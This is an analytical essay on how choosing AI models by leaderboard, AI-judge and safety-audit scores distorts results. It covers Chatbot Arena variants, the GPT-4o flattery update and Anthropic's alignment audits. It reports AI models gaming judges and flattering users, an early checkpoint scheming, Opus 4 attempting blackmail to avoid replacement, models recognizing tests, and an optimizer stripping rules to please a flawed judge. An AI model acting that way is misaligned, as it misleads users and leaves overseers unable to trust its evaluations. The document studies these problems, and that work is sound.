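Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, assembled records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers tested unnamed variants on LMArena's live site and published the score of only one. To count the variants, they collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They traced 27 variants to Meta, all tested in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. These counts are approximate because models' answers about who trained them are sometimes wrong. Private testing was common, though, since LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on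 the leaderboard.

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, publishing only the best of 20 variants of differing strength raised the score by about 50 points. On the real leaderboard, they entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The confidence intervals overlapped in both cases, so these trials show how far luck can move a model's rank, but they are too small to measure the gain from publishing only the best entry.

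LMArena's operators disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to "The Leaderboard Illusion" Writeup*. They reported that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that this advantage shrinks to zero as fresh votes arrive. They also objected that the 100-point gain in an early version of the simulation depended entirely on how much its creators assumed the variants differ. The current version shows a gain of 50 points.

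The estimates differ mainly because they answer different questions:

| Estimate | Variants tested | Do the variants differ in strength? | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation by Singh and colleagues | 20 | Yes | About 50 points |
| Formula from Singh and colleagues, 3,000 votes each | 50 | No | 17.7 points |
| Simulation by LMArena, 3,000 votes each | 50 | No | About 11 points |

When the variants are identical, any gain comes from luck, and the two sides nearly agree. The 17.7 figure is a formula's upper limit, and the exact average for the best of 50 identical variants is about 14. With fewer votes, luck adds more to the score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) resampled 4,676 Arena matches and estimated the gain from choosing the best of 27 at 32 to 56 points, depending on the scoring setup.

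Real variants differ in how often voters prefer them, so most of the gain from choosing the top scorer is not luck. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from Singh and colleagues, and each variant receives 3,000 votes. By the best-of-N arithmetic, the winner of 50 will lead the average variant by about 47 points. About 43 of those points reflect voters' real preference for it, and the other 4 or so are luck that fresh votes would remove.

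Arena's operators are right that luck is a small, temporary problem because the site keeps collecting votes. They promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive after release if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Singh and colleagues are also right that choosing among variants brings a lasting advantage. The operators answer in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that this advantage is legitimate because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a good answer if the developer releases the winning variant and its users want what Arena's voters want.

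The two sides also disagree about whether private testing is fair. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory testing private models in the period they observed, and they argue that only some developers knew it was allowed. The operators reply that they published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for.

### Close races at the top

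Even if every developer entered only one model, luck would determine much of the order at the top of many leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 paper, estimated this effect by resampling prompts, which imitates rerunning a leaderboard with new questions of the same kind. In data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by accuracy on questions with known answers, the reported winner was truly the best model in only 0% to 58% of resamples. The paper recommends publishing the set of models that could plausibly be the best instead of a single winner, and these sets contained 8 to 35 models. A simulation of Chatbot Arena showed the same instability.

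Ranking nearly equal models in the wrong order does little harm, as on Kaggle, so the more useful figure is how much the winner's score overstates its ability.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much picking the highest-scoring model inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on that set, and recorded how far the winner's score there exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After rescaling these gaps to the full number of tasks, they concluded that top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. To check the method, they ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. Correcting for the estimated inflation cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

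On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the correction lowered two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. That drop is slightly larger than the typical gain from one record to the next. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated error. A developer who took each new record as proof that its latest change had worked would often have been wrong.

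Outsiders cannot tell how many private variants a developer tested before publishing a score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore asked how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stopped being convincing. The answer depends on how many mistakes the variants share. In their examples, 27 sibling models offer only as many chances for a lucky score as 5 to 19 unrelated models would.

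Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, comparing 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to be statistically significant even with no hidden variants. The top model's lead passed an ordinary significance test, but it would fail if the developer had picked that model from 27 variants, unless the variants' scores were very closely correlated. Yang and Chen take the figure of 27 from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and they have no evidence about how many variants any developer on this leaderboard tried. Their guarantee holds only if the developer fixed its list of variants in advance, so it does not cover a team that designs each new variant from the last result.

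### Llama 4 Maverick and the voters' tastes

In April 2025 Meta released Maverick, the mid-sized Llama 4 model. A different version of Maverick took second place on Chatbot Arena with 1417 points, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's materials described the ranked model as an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality". LMArena tightened its policies and said Meta should have made this clearer.

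The operators then added the released version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that it ranked 32nd by 12 April, but that many models' scores were nearly equal. LMArena also published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental variant. The variant's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often used emoji.

More votes would not have corrected the experimental variant's rank, because voters liked its answers and would have kept favouring it. A "provisional" label would have expired after 2,000 votes with the variant still near the top.

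It remains unclear how much of the rank came from choosing among the 27 private variants and how much from training a model to please voters. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores. Meta denied having trained on test questions and said early users had seen uneven quality because of early problems in the software that ran the model. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His statement supports the view that Meta chose a variant for one leaderboard, but it doesn't show how Meta chose it.

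Chatbot Arena's operators had already tried to separate style from content. LMSYS (2024) added each answer's length and its number of headers, lists and bold passages to the statistical model behind the ratings. The adjusted rating estimates how often a model would win if these features gave neither side an advantage. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. With this control, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth.

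A fall of three places suggests that length and layout explain only part of the experimental Maverick's appeal. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a language model to label the tone of each answer, then adjusted for tone and emoji as well. The experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell, and Claude 3.7, whose style is more neutral, rose. Such corrections work only on measured features, so a variant that voters prefer for some other reason will keep its lead.

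Whether a preference for friendly, well-formatted answers is a bias depends on what the ratings are for. LMSYS observed that people care about an answer's style as well as its content. The Decoder reported that when critics objected to pre-release testing, the operators replied that if it "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". A company whose customers like the same style would be right to choose the variant that voters prefer.

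That defence is weaker when a product's users differ from the site's visitors. Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena's visitors lean towards software developers and that the site rejects prompts longer than 12,000 characters. A published sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Short chats are weak evidence about work with long documents. In a reading test with stories of 120,000 tokens, the released Maverick scored 28.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%, although the experimental Maverick had ranked directly below Gemini on Chatbot Arena. The two Mavericks were different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

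### Training on the leaderboard's own data

Developers can also learn from a leaderboard's data what kinds of answers score well. A company that serves its own model to Chatbot Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to that model, and testing more variants brings in more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data.

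Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again, so some new votes are on old questions. Of the prompts Cohere received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure the benefit, the group trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, using the same amount of data each time but a different share from Chatbot Arena. They then had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding prompts from the site. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

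| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of fitting to the leaderboard. The result is consistent with that, but training on conversations seldom teaches a model many new facts, so MMLU scores would probably have stayed flat even if the answers had become much more useful. Testing helpfulness on prompts from another source would have distinguished better between the two explanations.

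LMArena objected that the experiment doesn't show anything about Chatbot Arena because a language model, not human voters, did the judging. The objection is fair, although rankings on Arena-Hard had closely matched the voters' rankings. The experiment is still evidence about an AI judge, because changing only the source of the training data doubled the score that GPT-4o gave.

### Leaderboards with AI judges

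Three popular leaderboards, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, used a language model as the judge. In MT-Bench, the judge grades answers to 80 two-part questions. In AlpacaEval, it compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for Arena-Hard. A version of GPT-4 first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the candidate's answer with one from an older GPT-4 and records its preference on a five-point scale. It repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, for a total of 1,000 judgments per candidate across all prompts.

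These leaderboards became targets for research on preference optimization, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to produce answers that people or judges prefer. Feuer and colleagues found that many papers proposing new methods reported their results mainly or only on these judged benchmarks, though some abstracts claimed better reasoning, greater accuracy or less harm. When researchers develop a method to win a judge's preference and then report only that preference, readers cannot tell whether the model improved or only suits the judge better. The study covered what the papers reported, so it does not show how many research teams also used the same scores to choose their training settings.

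One model with 8 billion parameters ranked above GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. Feuer and colleagues describe its answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite whatever the prompt, and call this "stylistic reward hacking". To find out what the judge was rewarding, they had it rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. With a panel of four judges, style ratings had an average correlation of 0.999 with overall scores across models, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

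These correlations probably overstate the role of style. The judge gave all its ratings together, so a good overall impression could have raised the style rating as easily as the reverse. A second experiment avoids this problem because it changed the answers themselves. Feuer and colleagues took the highest-scoring model's answers, altered every one of them in the same way, and had GPT-4o mini score them again:

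| Change to every answer | Fall in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A team that used this judge to choose between an accurate, terse model and a fluent model with a serious error in every answer would probably have chosen the fluent one. GPT-4o mini was a cheap substitute for the leaderboard's usual judge, and newer judges are better at catching factual errors, so these penalty sizes are out of date. The experiment still shows how to check any judge before selecting models by its scores, by damaging answers in known ways and seeing which kinds of damage lower the score.

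When Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's prompts with questions from non-technical internet forums, the ranking of models barely changed. This result doesn't show whether the benchmark measured general ability or the judge rewarded a style that the models used on every subject.

To tell these apart, the group built SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests of knowledge, safety and instruction-following, with 152,380 questions that have known answers. They ran it on a large collection of models post-trained with different methods, many of them from the same base model, Llama 3 8B. Judge scores did not correlate with any of the three abilities. The amount and variety of examples in the first stage of post-training predicted improvement better than the choice of preference method did.

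This is the most direct evidence from the period that judged leaderboards could reward changes that didn't improve scores on exact tests. The preferred models may still have been better for users. Versions of one base model have nearly the same factual knowledge, so their scores on knowledge tests vary little and any correlation is hard to detect. Exact tests also leave out much of what people value in an answer, such as clarity. In a comparison of eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's human ratings also agreed only moderately with two collections of exact tests (0.65 and 0.68), while Arena-Hard agreed less (0.51 and 0.40). The gap between leaderboards and exact tests is partly a difference between preference and accuracy, and the AI judge widened it.

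In 2024, AlpacaEval introduced a length-controlled win rate to correct for the best-known bias of AI judges, their preference for longer answers. The method fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from the two systems, the prompt and the difference in answer length, then calculates how often each system would win if the lengths were equal. Chatbot Arena's style control uses the same idea. Because the method estimates the effect of length from the judge's own choices, it can correct for a dislike of long answers as well as a preference for them, which is useful now that many judges penalize padding. AlpacaEval's correction doesn't adjust for tone, confidence or formatting, so researchers who optimize for the corrected score can still exploit those.

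All three leaderboards are now mainly of historical interest because their judges and reference models are several generations old. Much of the competition has moved to tasks that software can check, such as those in SWE-bench Verified, and to benchmarks that refresh their questions, such as LiveBench. Xu and colleagues still included AlpacaEval 2 in their 2026 analysis, along with WildBench, which also uses an AI judge. Their correction removes the effect of luck from the top scores on both leaderboards, but not the effect of judge bias.

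## Developers' accounts of selecting models by score

Outsiders had to reconstruct much of what happened on the public leaderboards, for example by asking unnamed models who had trained them. Developers know which candidates they compared and which scores they used to choose between them, and a few have published what they did. Their accounts are good evidence of how teams use scores but weaker evidence of what selection caused. Teams seldom ship the candidates they reject, and most train on a score and select by it in the same project, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Developers also choose which episodes to write about.

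### Llama 2 and a judge with two jobs

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second family of open models, gives one of the more specific accounts of selecting models by score. Meta trained two AI judges, known as reward models, on people's choices between pairs of answers, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It then improved the chat model in five rounds. In each round it trained several variants that differed in some part of the recipe, and chose among them by how much their scores from the latest reward models had improved. To save money and iterate faster, Meta had people rate only the major versions.

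Meta also used the reward models to train the chat model. In the early rounds, the chat model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta trained it further on the answer that scored highest. Later rounds added reinforcement learning on the scores. A variant could therefore win the comparison because it had become more useful or because it had better learned what the reward models scored highly, and the scores could not show which.

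On pairs of answers that Meta had held back for testing, the helpfulness judge chose the answer people preferred 63.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4. Its accuracy was 80.7% when people found one answer significantly better and 54.7% when they saw almost no difference. Landesberg later found that other judges were also less accurate on close pairs. A judge like this can still rank two variants correctly over many prompts, but only if its errors don't systematically favor one variant.

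Meta's researchers acknowledged this risk, quoting Goodhart's law in Strathern's wording. To "ensure our measure won't diverge from the human preferences", they also scored the models with a more general reward model, trained on a mix of public preference data. They reported that they had "not yet observed any such divergence" and suggested that updating the model in rounds might be helping to prevent it.

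That explanation is plausible. Meta collected new human comparisons between rounds, some of them on answers from its newest models, and trained better reward models as the data came in. If the chat model had learned to exploit a flaw in a judge, people would have seen such answers in the next batch and could have marked them down. The second reward model is a weaker protection because it had learned from other people's choices between chat answers, and those people may have shared some of the same tastes, such as a liking for long replies.

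At least one decline did not show up in the scores. By the third round, the chat model had become worse at writing rhyming poems, although Meta describes the rounds as a continuous improvement. The team found the problem by reading the model's output. They attributed it to training each version only on answers from the version before, and fixed it by adding the best answers from all earlier rounds.

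Meta also compared its Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT. Llama 2's lead was largest when Meta's own reward models scored the responses. The researchers warned that these could favour their own model, so they also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it preferred the final Llama 2 more than 60% of the time. Human raters preferred Llama 2 in 36% of comparisons, called 31.5% ties and preferred ChatGPT in the rest, so Llama 2 won about 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The lead was smaller when the evaluator was less involved in the model's development, which is the pattern judge bias would produce. But GPT-4 judged about 2,200 prompts, most of them about safety, while people judged about 4,000 different prompts about helpfulness, none of which involved coding or reasoning. The raters also agreed with one another only moderately, so the size of the bias is unknown.

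### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update caused the model to flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update passed review.

OpenAI first gives each candidate offline evaluations, which are prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Experienced staff then talk to the model to judge how it feels to use, and the company tests it for safety. Finally, an A/B test gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The offline evaluations of this update generally looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt"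 slightly off, but their complaints were mostly about tone and style. Nobody listed flattery as a problem, and the review had no test for it.

The scores favored the update, but testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

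Training had produced the flattery that the release decision let through. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Thumbs ratings were also among the measures in the A/B test, so the company trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to help decide whether to release it. Although the users in the test were new, a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on the same measure again. Similarly, testing a model on new questions with the judge used in development can show whether its earlier score was due to luck, but not whether the judge is biased.

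OpenAI's method of assembling updates may have contributed too. The company tests many small changes separately and merges the promising ones into one model. Each change in this update had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that several of them together may have made the model flatter users. Selecting changes one by one can do this whenever a score rewards a trait that nobody measures, because each change may add too little of the trait for a tester to notice, but the amounts add up in the merged model. OpenAI did test the merged model, but those evaluations didn't measure flattery either.

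Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its review and treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early trial so that users could give feedback before release. OpenAI had also promised changes to its training methods and system prompts in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week.

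A test for flattery closes one gap, but once developers choose candidates by its score, they can fit that score too. Testers' impressions are harder to fit and were right in this case, but one case can't show how often they are right. The public heard about a launch that went badly after testers had doubts, but not about any that went well after similar doubts. OpenAI didn't specify whether AI judges or fixed rules scored the offline evaluations, so the episode is better evidence about releasing models by score in general than about AI judges.

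### Claude Opus 4 and tests that developers repeat

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card describing the model and its safety tests. The card included what Anthropic called its first detailed alignment assessment, which examined whether the model had hidden goals, deceived people or undermined its developers. Anthropic wrote that it had tested the model "continuously throughout finetuning" and would report both the final results and earlier trends, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude 4 You*.

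Soon afterwards, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected to the method. As nostalgebraist understood it, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many checkpoints, used the results to guide training and stopped when a checkpoint passed enough of them. Any model released this way will pass most of the tests, so passing them is no longer much evidence that the model is safe. A deceptive model that recognized the tests would also pass, as would a model that had learned to behave only in the tested situations. The released checkpoint might also be the first to pass by chance, with the same tendency to misbehave as the others.

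Suppose every checkpoint misbehaves in 5% of conversations, and the test consists of 40 conversations. Each checkpoint then has a 13% chance of passing the test without misbehaving. If the developer tests twelve checkpoints, there is an 81% chance that at least one passes by luck, and that checkpoint will still misbehave in 5% of its conversations with users. A test of 400 conversations would practically eliminate this kind of luck, but it would not detect a model that behaves well only in the kinds of situation the test covers.

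The critique also cited an outside evaluation by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo had examined an early checkpoint and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic believed that the final model would do better, but Apollo never tested it. Nostalgebraist wanted Anthropic to set aside some evaluations and run them only on the final checkpoint, much as the developers of the open model Tülu 3 had kept some benchmarks unseen. Nostalgebraist cautioned that if a model fails such a test and the developer goes back to fix it, that test has started to guide development too.

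Three people who had worked on the assessment answered. Sam Bowman wrote that the real stopping rule was closer to continuing until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. The team had given more weight to evaluations that had influenced training less. But he acknowledged that there was no complete separation, because the team hadn't deliberately ignored any evaluation until the end. He also saw an advantage in testing many checkpoints, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in its development, for example by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests.

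Sam Marks disputed that the team had worked from a fixed set of tests. He said most of the assessment used adaptive methods, in which people or AI systems search for inputs that make the model behave badly. Marks conceded that developers could still optimize against these methods by training until their best searches stopped finding anything. But he didn't think the team had iterated hard against the assessment, and in some cases it had only documented what it found. In one constructed test, Opus 4 tried to blackmail a developer who was about to replace it. The team didn't understand why, and decided against training on similar examples because that would have been too narrow a fix.

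Evan Hubinger said readers should take the card as a report of evaluations rather than an argument that the model was safe. Marks agreed and said the case for releasing Opus 4 rested mainly on its limited ability to cause a catastrophe.

The published failures are the best evidence for the team's side. A developer that had selected hard for a clean assessment would not have published a card describing blackmail. At launch, Bowman also reported that skilled testers could still get the model to help with some obviously harmful requests, and that the team had discovered that training data it had prepared was left out. Using test feedback to find missing data is good practice because adding the data repairs the underlying fault.

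But the exchange also showed how hard it is to remember which tests shaped a model. Marks first wrote that the team had not tried to reduce Opus 4's tendency to take drastic action on its own, such as reporting its users to the authorities. He later corrected this, saying there had been some mitigation, though he doubted it had much effect. If a co-author can get this wrong within weeks, a developer needs a written record of which results influenced which training decisions.

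Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), a later assessment of whether Opus 4 might sabotage its developers' work, says that results from the alignment evaluations mostly influenced broad choices, such as how much training to devote to harmlessness. As an experiment, Anthropic also trained the model on a few dozen prompts made with the same tools as its automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model tests another in invented scenarios. It saw no appreciable change in behaviour, even in the narrow areas the prompts addressed. The audit tool generates new scenarios as it runs, and the team kept adding evaluations during training. Anthropic made no meaningful use of the tests of sabotage ability during training.

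A few dozen prompts are very unlikely to have taught the model the specifics of the audit. The broad choices deserve more attention. Picking one of eight levels of harmlessness training conveys only three bits of information, but it affects nearly every answer the model gives. If an audit's judge had a general preference, such as for cautious wording, a few choices like this could build it into the product. Anthropic has given no sign that this happened.

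The risk report also describes failures unrelated to selection. Anthropic could not be sure that it had kept a published sycophancy test out of its training data, because the test's files lacked the marker that tells developers to exclude them. That test was one of five sources for the system card's findings on sycophancy. In short tests before release, Opus 4 usually rebutted simulated users who expressed delusions, but a larger study after release found that it did so less reliably when the user kept insisting over a long conversation. Anthropic then changed the system prompt and the training of newer models. A model can pass such a test without any selection pressure if the test covers only the easy part of the problem.

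### Audit scores in the 2026 system cards

By 2026, the automated behavioural audit had become Anthropic's headline comparison between models. The system card for Claude Opus 5 describes it as Anthropic's "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview, describes about 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model plays the users and the tools, and a separate judge model scores the result on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. With so many sessions, luck should have little effect on the overall score. The preferences of the judge and the investigator are a bigger concern, because they stay the same from one release to the next.

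Anthropic doesn't simply ship whichever model scores best. It released Claude Mythos 5.1 while reporting a slight regression on the audit. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the card, the model did better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5, and Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". A developer that kept training until the audit improved would not have published that result. A developer could still use the audit to choose among checkpoints of one model, and comparing finished models wouldn't show how often it did.

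Models have also become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seemed to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. If the effects grow, selecting checkpoints by audit score would favour the ones that behave best when they recognize an audit. New scenarios would not correct this unless they were also more realistic.

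*Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, examines Anthropic's February 2026 report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement concerns the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning how reliably the assessment would detect a real problem. Low sensitivity makes a pass less informative, even when developers have not selected the model by its score. In MacDermott's example, passing the test raised the chance that a model was good from 10% to 50%. If the test had passed 60% of bad models instead of 10%, the chance would have risen to only 14%. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later release, questions whether the audit's measures capture what they are meant to capture and whether very similar model judges can support a "very low" rating, but it does not argue that the model is unsafe.

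Keeping a check separate from training also depends on software working as intended. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation processes but did not consider them a significant safety risk. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* examines one of them, a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought (CoT) to the reward function, which calculates the scores used in training. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and developers read it for signs of deception. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6.

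This kind of exposure can turn a check into a target even if no one intends it. A model that earns lower rewards for suspicious reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent, which would make the text less useful as evidence. The 8% figure measures how much text the error exposed, not how much the model learned from it.

### Prompt loops in commercial use

Large developers describe their loops in general terms, and training and selection are hard to separate in their accounts. Vansh Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, comes closer to isolating selection and redesign. Wahi, who also wrote the theoretical comparison of weights, selection and prompts, ran automatic loops for several months in 2026 on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. One model rewrote another model's prompts, and the loop kept changes that scored well, without changing any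 weights.

The prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary came from this work. The system flagged clauses that broke company policy and explained each decision, and an AI judge checked whether the explanation agreed with a human reviewer's. The judge gave weight to certain terms, so the optimizer changed the prompt to make every explanation begin with a fixed passage full of them. This edit raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving precision.

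Some of that rise may have corrected scores that were unfairly low. In another case, the judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, although the system and the reviewer agreed that the clause was invalid. The loop could have gained points by getting correct answers like this one to pass, as well as by disguising bad ones. A rate of 23.1% fits 3 cases out of 13 and a rate of 80% fits 12 out of 15, but none of the test sets Wahi lists has a size that could produce both. The number of scored cases probably changed between the measurements, so the rise may not accurately reflect the size of the effect.

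The emptied prompt belonged to an AI judge that rated software, and the optimizer was trying to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. Without its scoring criteria, the judge wrote loose prose, and error-handling code entered a default of 3 out of 5 for each missing rating. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the original judge's many 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell slightly. The improvement came from the error-handling code and not from the judge's preferences. A person found the problem during an audit.

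Mistakes in the reference answers can have the same effect. A data-processing bug labelled some illegal contracts as compliant, including one that lacked required tax clauses. When the system correctly flagged the missing clauses, the judge followed the label and marked the answer wrong. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which made the product worse for every later contract, whereas a single evaluation would only have produced one wrong score.

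Wahi also reports that a prompt for judging software agreed with the reference ratings on 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Wahi interprets this drop as overfitting, which probably did cause some of it. But even without any tuning, agreement on 12 of 15 directories is compatible with a true rate as low as 52%. Also, senior engineers rated only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated to their ratings labelled the other 39. If the tuning set was the 15 that the engineers rated, some of the drop may reflect the change from human to model labels.

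Six successive versions of that judge's prompt agreed with the reference ratings on between 23 and 28 of the 54 directories. Four rounds of rewriting the criteria did not improve on the first version. The best result came from requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score, which Wahi calls the only reliable gain. That version agreed exactly with the reference ratings on three more directories than the first, and its mean error fell from 0.67 to 0.57. The improvement may be real, but luck could explain much of it, because this was the best of six versions compared on only 54 directories.

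Small test sets are tempting because running tests uses most of the tokens. In the one run that Wahi measured in full, diagnosing failures, writing a change and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the 100 test cases took about 45 million. The test sets ranged from 9 to 100 cases, most had fewer than 20, and Wahi usually ran each test once. All the models came from one company's 2026 family, and outsiders can't rerun the work. Wahi describes how each failure happened, which makes the individual accounts credible, but they can't show how common such failures are.

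In the largest run, the optimization loop worked with 81 cases and had no access to the details of 19 others. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the first group (nine more passes) and 10.5 on the second (two more passes). Rerunning an unchanged test typically moved the total by up to one pass. Wahi treats this as the only result strong enough to support a claim that an improvement generalized. However, an AI judge scored both groups against written requirements, so a prompt tuned to that judge's preferences could have raised both pass rates by the same amount.

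## Safeguards that limit what the score reveals

Hiding some test items from an optimizer, as Wahi did in the largest prompt run, protects them only while nobody acts on their results. If a team reads the hidden score after every round and uses it to design the next prompt, the hidden items start to influence development too. The team could write new questions each time, but it takes less work to keep the hidden questions and reveal less about each result.

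*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the simplest argument for limiting what a score reveals. Suppose everything a team has learned from its hidden questions fits in $k$ bits. There are then at most $2^k$ possible messages the team could have received, and each leads to one next candidate. If a misleading result has probability $\beta$ for a candidate designed without the hidden questions, it has probability at most $2^k\beta$ for a candidate designed after $k$ bits of feedback. Each additional bit doubles this bound, so a test that reveals few bits in total can stay trustworthy for many rounds.

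### Reporting only clear improvements

Public contests have to show contestants some kind of score. *The Ladder*, by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, gives a rule for doing so safely. The organizer sets a margin, keeps track of the best score so far, and scores each new candidate on the hidden items. If the new score beats the best by more than the margin, the organizer publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and it becomes the new best. Otherwise the organizer publishes the old best again.

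Suppose the support team's best score is 7.8 and the margin is 0.2. A candidate that scores 7.9 or 6.5 gets the reply 7.8, while one that scores 8.24 gets 8.2. On a scale from 1 to 10, the published score can rise at most 45 times, however many candidates the team submits, so the replies carry little information.

With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden items, the Ladder's worst-case error is roughly proportional to $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. An ordinary leaderboard, which publishes every score, can have an error proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$ if a contestant submits random answers and combines the lucky ones. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's possible error by ten and the Ladder's by about 1.3. Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard strongly inflated the score, while the Ladder's score stayed within the range expected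 from luck. Random answers set few records on the Ladder because each lucky record makes the next one harder to reach.

The formal guarantee is weak for small tests. For 100 rounds and a margin of 5 points out of 100, the proven bound on the error is about 15 points with 10,000 hidden items. With 200 items it is 76 points, which is too loose to help the support team. The version in the simulation sets its own margin, equal to one standard error of the difference between the new candidate and the best one. A candidate exactly as good as the best would clear that margin about one time in six, so this version limits how much luck accumulates but doesn't show that each accepted improvement is real.

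The Ladder also assumes that each contestant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five engineers who each track their own best prompt on the same hidden questions are probably equivalent to a contestant with five accounts.

Blum and Hardt suggest that their Ladder rule helps explain why reusing a test often does little harm. Developers who react only when a candidate clearly beats the previous best are in effect already following it.

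### Checking an open score against a hidden one

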